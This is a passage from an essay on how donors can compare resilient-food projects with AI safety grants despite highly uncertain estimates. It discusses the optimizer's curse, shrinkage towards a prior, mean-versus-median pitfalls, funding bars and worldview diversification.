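| | A nuclear war starts | Partly modelled | Records of false alarms |
| | Smoke blocks the sun and harvests fail | Modelled | Fire, climate and crop simulations |
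| | Production grows fast enough | Modelled | Pilot results, surveys of existing industry |
| | Governments use the plans and share food | Judged | Behaviour in smaller crises |
| | Food prevents lasting damage to civilisation | Judged | No comparable case |
| AI safety | Money pays for researchers | Measured | Grant totals, salaries |
| | They bring others into the field | Measurable, but judged in the 2022 study | Career records |
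| | Their methods make today's systems safer | Measured | Experiments |
| | Developers use methods that still work on dangerous systems | Judged | Extrapolation from today's systems |
| | More research removes a share of the AI risk | Judged | No comparable case |
| | AI would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe | Judged | Forecasts and surveys |

Even a modelled link may be based on very little data. Denkenberger and colleagues quote records showing that the United States held between 43 and 255 "missile display conferences" a year from 1977 to 1983 to assess possible attacks. A model is still needed to connect these conferences to a launch, and the records don't cover deliberate attacks.

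The chain for resilient foods has more links that researchers can measure or model, but both chains end in judgements, which account for most of the total error. Suppose the measured links could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the judged links by a factor of 100. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 105. Perfect measurements would only reduce that to a factor of 100.

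Measurements are more useful for choosing between projects in the same field than across fields. The estimated benefits of two food pilots depend on the same guess about how badly a famine would damage the future, so the guess cancels when a donor compares them, but not when the donor compares a food pilot with an AI grant. A trial can also end a project early if it shows that nobody can produce the food, because the project would then save no lives in a famine of any severity.

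AI safety funders could measure more than they do. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) suggests comparing the people a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected, though he thinks suitable cases will be rare. The comparison would show whether the fellowship changed people's careers, but funders would still have to judge how much those careers reduced the risk.

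### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Poor evidence makes an estimate uncertain, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with an error whose standard deviation is 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high by 0.85. With 30 options, it is too high by about 2.

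Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates usually multiply, so one standard deviation of error might be a factor of ten. In that case, the best-looking of three equally good options would typically look 7 times better than it is, and the best-looking of 30 would look more than 100 times better.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If the three values are spaced one standard deviation of estimation error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.07.

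Resilient foods attracted donors' attention partly because their estimated return was so high, which is a reason to expect that the estimate is too high. The same concern applies to AI safety, because the existential-risk community chose it from a long list of causes.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which describes what the analyst would have expected before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument to donors in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to choosing charities by multiplying rough guesses, because this gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement.

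His example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each giving the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the restaurants would score 3.97 and 4.70.

For cost-effectiveness estimates, the equivalent calculation is

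adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

A larger error lowers the weight w and brings the result closer to the prior mean. When errors are multiplicative, the analyst applies the formula to logarithms.

Suppose a donor compares two hypothetical projects with a typical existential-risk grant. Project A looks 100 times as good as the grant, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Project B looks 10 times as good, and its estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 3. In both cases, 19 in 20 errors would fall within the stated factor, which is about two standard deviations.

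The donor's prior is that 19 in 20 projects are within a factor of 10 of the typical grant. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the prior, 1 for A's error and 0.25 for B's. The weight on A's estimate is therefore 0.2, and the weight on B's is 0.8:

- A: 0.2 × log 100 = 0.4, and 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5
- B: 0.8 × log 10 = 0.8, and 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3

A's advantage shrinks from 100 to 2.5 and B's only from 10 to 6.3, so B now looks better. These figures are medians, and the means are higher because some chance of a very large benefit remains, especially for A. The table also shows the results if the donor thinks projects vary more.

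| 19 in 20 projects lie within | A: median | A: mean | B: median | B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 10 of the typical grant | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| a factor of 100 of the typical grant | 10 | 38 | 8.7 | 10 |

With the wider prior, A is slightly ahead on the median and almost four times as good on the mean. The evidence about the projects is the same in both rows, so the ranking depends on how much the donor believes projects vary.

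A donor can apply the same method to the 2022 study. Its published ranges imply medians of about 630 basis points per billion dollars for the average resilient-food dollar in the survey model, 1,550 in Sandberg's model, and 4.5 for the next AI safety dollar. The donor could centre the prior roughly on 2.2, the median of the funding bars Vasco Grilo collected for *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* If 19 in 20 projects are within a factor of 10 of that, the three medians shrink to about 8, 90 and 2.6.

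Resilient foods stay ahead by a factor of 3 in the survey model and 35 in Sandberg's, but the 35 is misleading. The formula reduces an estimate less when its range is narrow, so it favors overconfident estimates. Sandberg's ranges are narrow because he was confident, not because he had better data. If his errors are really as large as the survey model's, his estimate of 90 falls to about 10.

### Where does the prior come from?

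Karnofsky admits that it is usually impossible to write down a good prior for charity. It isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. He prefers to state an intuition openly and let others criticise it.

A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread between charities matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by up to a factor of 10, and for $4,500 if they differ by up to a factor of 10,000.

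Another dispute is over how much weight to give extreme claims. Karnofsky considers a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claimed benefit X whose standard error is also X. If both follow bell curves, the adjusted benefit is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the larger claim deserves less attention.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that bell curves, even on a logarithmic scale, are wrong for such cases. He pointed out that some health programmes do harm, while others save so much money that their cost per life approaches zero. If very good opportunities are more common than a bell curve allows, a high estimate should be discounted less. Neither side can settle this for existential risk, because nobody has a set of completed projects with known results.

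That lack of data is the main objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst who ran GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models. He thinks Smith and Winkler's remedy may work well for an organisation that can compare many past estimates with measured outcomes, but that most donors can't. When asked for the chance that anyone will emulate a whole brain on a computer in his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. A prior made that way may look more scientific than the guess it is meant to correct.

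He is right that shrinkage can't produce a precise discount here, but it is still useful for working out what a donor must believe. In the invented example, anyone who prefers A has to think that existential-risk projects vary enormously in value, and the donor can argue about that directly.

### When the average and the odds disagree

One project can do more good than another on average but less good in most cases. This can happen with two hypothetical projects whose benefits follow lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

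| | Steady project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Median benefit | 5 | 1 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 2.5 to 10 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Mean benefit | 5.5 | 50 |

The long shot's mean is 9 times as high, but the steady project does more good 72% of the time. Both figures are correct, because the ratio of means depends on how much good each project does, while the probability depends only on which one does more.

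A donor who wants the greatest expected benefit should in principle choose the long shot. But almost 90% of its mean benefit comes from the top 5% of outcomes, which have the least evidence. If benefits above 100 are impossible, the mean falls from 50 to 6.6, barely above the steady project's. A donor should therefore ask how much of any project's mean comes from the top few percent of outcomes, and whether anybody can describe how those outcomes could happen.

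The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model for comparing causes and found that, even for fairly simple projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs.

Sempere's estimate for technical AI safety research shows how confusing a mean can be. He assumes that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divides what its members have cost by that reduction. The median is $26.7 million per basis point of risk reduced, but the mean is $93.8 billion. The mean is so high because the community achieved almost nothing in a few simulated cases, which makes the cost per basis point in those cases enormous.

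If he instead averages the basis points of risk that each dollar removes, the result is 0.136 per million dollars, or about $7 million per basis point. The same simulation therefore makes AI safety research look either hopeless or excellent, depending on whether he averages dollars per basis point or basis points per dollar. Basis points per dollar is the right average for a donor with a fixed budget, who wants to know how much risk the money will remove.

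### What shrinkage cannot fix

Shrinkage assumes that errors have no consistent direction. If supporters of a project overstate its value by a factor of five, the analyst has to divide by five before shrinking the estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues expected ALLFED's affiliates to favour their own field and to underestimate their uncertainty. Ranges that are too narrow make the problem worse, because the formula then gives too much weight to an inflated estimate.

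They also suspected that people who guessed the survey's purpose would give favourable answers. AI safety researchers may likewise give favourable estimates of the value of AI safety. Asking people outside both fields would help, but outsiders know less about what the money could achieve.

The 2022 comparison also uses different kinds of model for its two sides, with the food model starting from the effect of a $100 million programme and the AI model from the effect of one researcher. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that biases would have been more likely to cancel if both models had the same structure. They could test this by also asking AI researchers how much of the AI risk another $100 million would remove.

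Adding more models helps less if they share assumptions. Averaging two independent estimates with equally large errors gives a standard error 29% smaller than that of either one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two estimates reduces the standard error by only 5%, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 11%. This is why Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when unrelated kinds of analysis support it.

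One assumption behind both fields is that surviving the near future preserves most of humanity's long-term value. Grilo disputes this. In his extreme example, preventing extinction before 2050 could mean only that the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He expects that preventing near-term extinction would mostly lead to futures only slightly better than extinction, and he complains that researchers have always guessed at how near-term survival affects the long-term future.

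His example isn't convincing as a general rule, since a patient who survives a heart attack usually lives more than another day. But the gain from preventing a catastrophe depends on how dangerous the following centuries are. If estimates in both fields overstate that gain by the same factor, correcting them leaves their ratio unchanged but sharply lowers the estimated value of work in both fields. A donor would then have more reason to compare the fields by how many people alive today each would save.

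Finally, nobody knows whether some effects would be good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In simple cases, such as posting a letter a minute late, there is no reason to expect the distant consequences to be good rather than bad, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. Complex cases are harder because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. A food plan could keep civilisation going after a war, but it could also make governments less afraid of starting one. Safety research could prevent an AI catastrophe, but it could also make AI more useful and so speed up its deployment.

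Sempere raises a similar worry about attention. The rationalist community, which overlaps with the AI safety community, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged others to build it. He suggests favouring research that seems unlikely to do harm, or accepting the risk. He also considers whether AI now gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference.

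Denkenberger and colleagues leave net harm out of the comparison, which works only if the chances of harm are nearly equal in both fields. Suppose each project has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. Each loses 80% of the expected value it would have if success were certain, so the ratio between them does not change. If one project's chance of harm rises to 50%, its expected value falls to zero. The lognormal curves used for shrinkage can't represent net harm because they contain no negative values.

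Denkenberger and colleagues suggest modelling effects over less than 1,000 years to reduce some of this uncertainty. A shorter period leaves out the most speculative consequences, but not a plan's effect on governments' fear of war, which would appear within decades.

### Why use numbers at all?

A funder with $10 million has to give it to someone or keep it, and either choice implies a view about which option is better. As *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, by amarcusdavis, puts it, "Everyone is modeling, even if they think they aren't." A donor who refuses to estimate the value of a food pilot still has to decide whether it deserves more than an AI grant.

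Writing the numbers down lets other people find mistakes in a way they couldn't with an unexplained preference. Smith and Winkler's paper, for example, gave the expected disappointment as 0.22 for options one standard deviation apart. They raised the figure to 0.54 in a 2007 correction, after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out an error in the simulation. GiveWell reports in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* that it found major problems in one of the most prominent sets of estimates for aid.

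Karnofsky answers that a formula people can check may leave out most of what its author knows. He also worries that if donors always follow the highest estimate, a charity does better by announcing an impressive goal and publishing few details than by revealing its failures. And a donor who trusts a very high estimate will see little reason to pay for an investigation, even though that is when one would be most useful.

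In a comment on the post, the person who supplied its mathematics distinguished between a goal and a way of working. Maximising expected value may be the right goal, he wrote, even if rules of thumb often serve it better than explicit calculations do. (Karnofsky names him as Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.)

Karnofsky's criticism is a good reason not to decide by calculation alone, but a weaker reason to keep the calculation private, since a donor can publish an estimate and explain why the final choice differs from it. Coverage Critic adds that donors should favour projects whose results they can observe. With a food pilot, they could agree a yield target in advance and stop funding if the pilot missed it. An AI safety grant could have a similar test, such as whether a method for detecting deception works on a new system.

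### A common bar

Some funders set a minimum return and fund whatever exceeds it, so they don't have to rank every project. For existential risk, they can express this minimum in basis points of risk removed per billion dollars. Sempere reviewed past proposals for the minimum and added his own in work published in 2026 but done a few years earlier.

| Bar | Cost per basis point | Basis points per billion dollars |
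|---|---|---|
| Sempere: fund enthusiastically | $5.4 million | 185 |
| Sempere: as good as technical AI safety research (median) | $26.7 million | 37 |
| Linch, a forum contributor, from gut feeling | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 |
| Median of the bars Grilo collected | $460 million | 2.2 |
| Sempere: reject anything worse | about $3 billion | 0.3 |
| Open Philanthropy, for comparison with global health | $20 billion | 0.05 |

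Sempere's most demanding bar is $5.4 million per basis point of risk reduced. He gets it by dividing the money available for existential risk, which he put at $3–15 billion, by a total risk of 7–30%, so at that price the money could roughly eliminate the risk. For his upper limit, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100% to zero. A grant that costs more than $3 billion per basis point would be less efficient than that project.

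He warns against confusing what a result is worth with what a donor should pay for it. He once valued a good pair of headphones at $6,000 to $100,000 because they helped him so much, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. Open Philanthropy's $20 billion is also an estimate of worth. It can be used to judge when existential-risk work would beat global health, but it doesn't measure what the best existential-risk grants cost.

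This weakens the outside benchmark that Denkenberger and colleagues gave their reviewers, which was also 0.05 basis points per billion dollars. If their figure has the same origin, it is far too low a standard for choosing between existential-risk projects.

The 2022 estimates for the average dollar spent on resilient food, 4,800 and 1,300 basis points per billion, exceed every benchmark in the table. The AI safety estimate, 17.5, exceeds Grilo's median but falls short of Sempere's AI benchmark, which shows how much two estimates of the same field can differ. Marie Buhl's estimate of 3.8 for food pilots also exceeds Grilo's median, but by less than a factor of two.

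A bar lets a donor assess one grant at a time and quickly reject hopeless ones, but it doesn't make the assessment more accurate. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, a grant worth a third of the bar will still pass almost a third of the time. The right bar also depends on how much money is available. Doubling the funds in Sempere's calculation would double the price he would pay per basis point, so a bar set before the recent growth in AI safety funding is probably too strict.

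### Models that compare every cause

Like the 2022 resilient-food study, Rethink Priorities' 2023 model draws each uncertain input from a range, but it uses one tool for projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. According to Grilo, the model leaves out any effects that existential-risk work has after the year 3023.

Sempere cites the model's default example as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8–20 billion and converts that to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point, or 3 to 7.5 basis points per billion dollars. The mistake overstates the example's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 80. The organisation behind the model calls it "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons".

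In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a newer model to divide donations among funds in three cause areas. The model accounts for uncertainty about moral weights, attitudes to risk, how to combine ethical views, and AI. Donors who disagree with the defaults can take a short quiz, the Donor Compass, to get their own allocation.

The quiz reveals moral disagreements and shows which ones change the result. A donor who cares only about existential risk will find it less useful, because Rethink Priorities chose the initial funds partly for their relevance to early users. The model can compare a food pilot with an AI grant only if the list includes funds that support each.

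The quiz can also introduce errors. A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* was baffled by a slider that discounts other causes in case AI cuts their benefits short. At 0% it changes nothing, and at 100% only AI work has any value. The commenter thought the model should already account for this risk. If it does, a donor who sets the slider above 0% will count the risk twice.

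Causes compared in a single model can still rest on evidence of very different quality. In *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities notes that models with very different levels of uncertainty are hard to compare, and finds that a Bayesian may give less weight to estimates the further they reach into the future.

### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

A funder can also divide the money before comparing projects. In this approach, which Open Philanthropy called worldview diversification, each set of values gets its own budget, and the funder looks for the best projects within each budget. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool similarly represents worldviews as parties whose size reflects how much confidence the donor has in them.

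Suppose a donor gives 60% weight to protecting the long-term future and 40% to helping people alive today. The donor would split $10 million by giving $6 million to whatever reduces existential risk the most and $4 million to whatever saves the most people alive today. Resilient foods could compete for both shares, since on the published figures they also save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than AI safety does.

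Splitting the money this way keeps the whole sum from depending on one contested value, such as how much future generations matter. An enormous estimate in one budget also cannot take money from the other. But the donor still has to choose the 60%, and to spend the $6 million, they have to judge how much of the AI risk more research would remove and how much lasting damage a famine would do.

Separate budgets can also leave good compromises unfunded. A project that ranks a close second in both budgets gets nothing, even if a donor who weighed the two worldviews together would have ranked it first. Amarcusdavis calls this the "bucket" problem, and would compare specific projects before deciding how much each cause receives.
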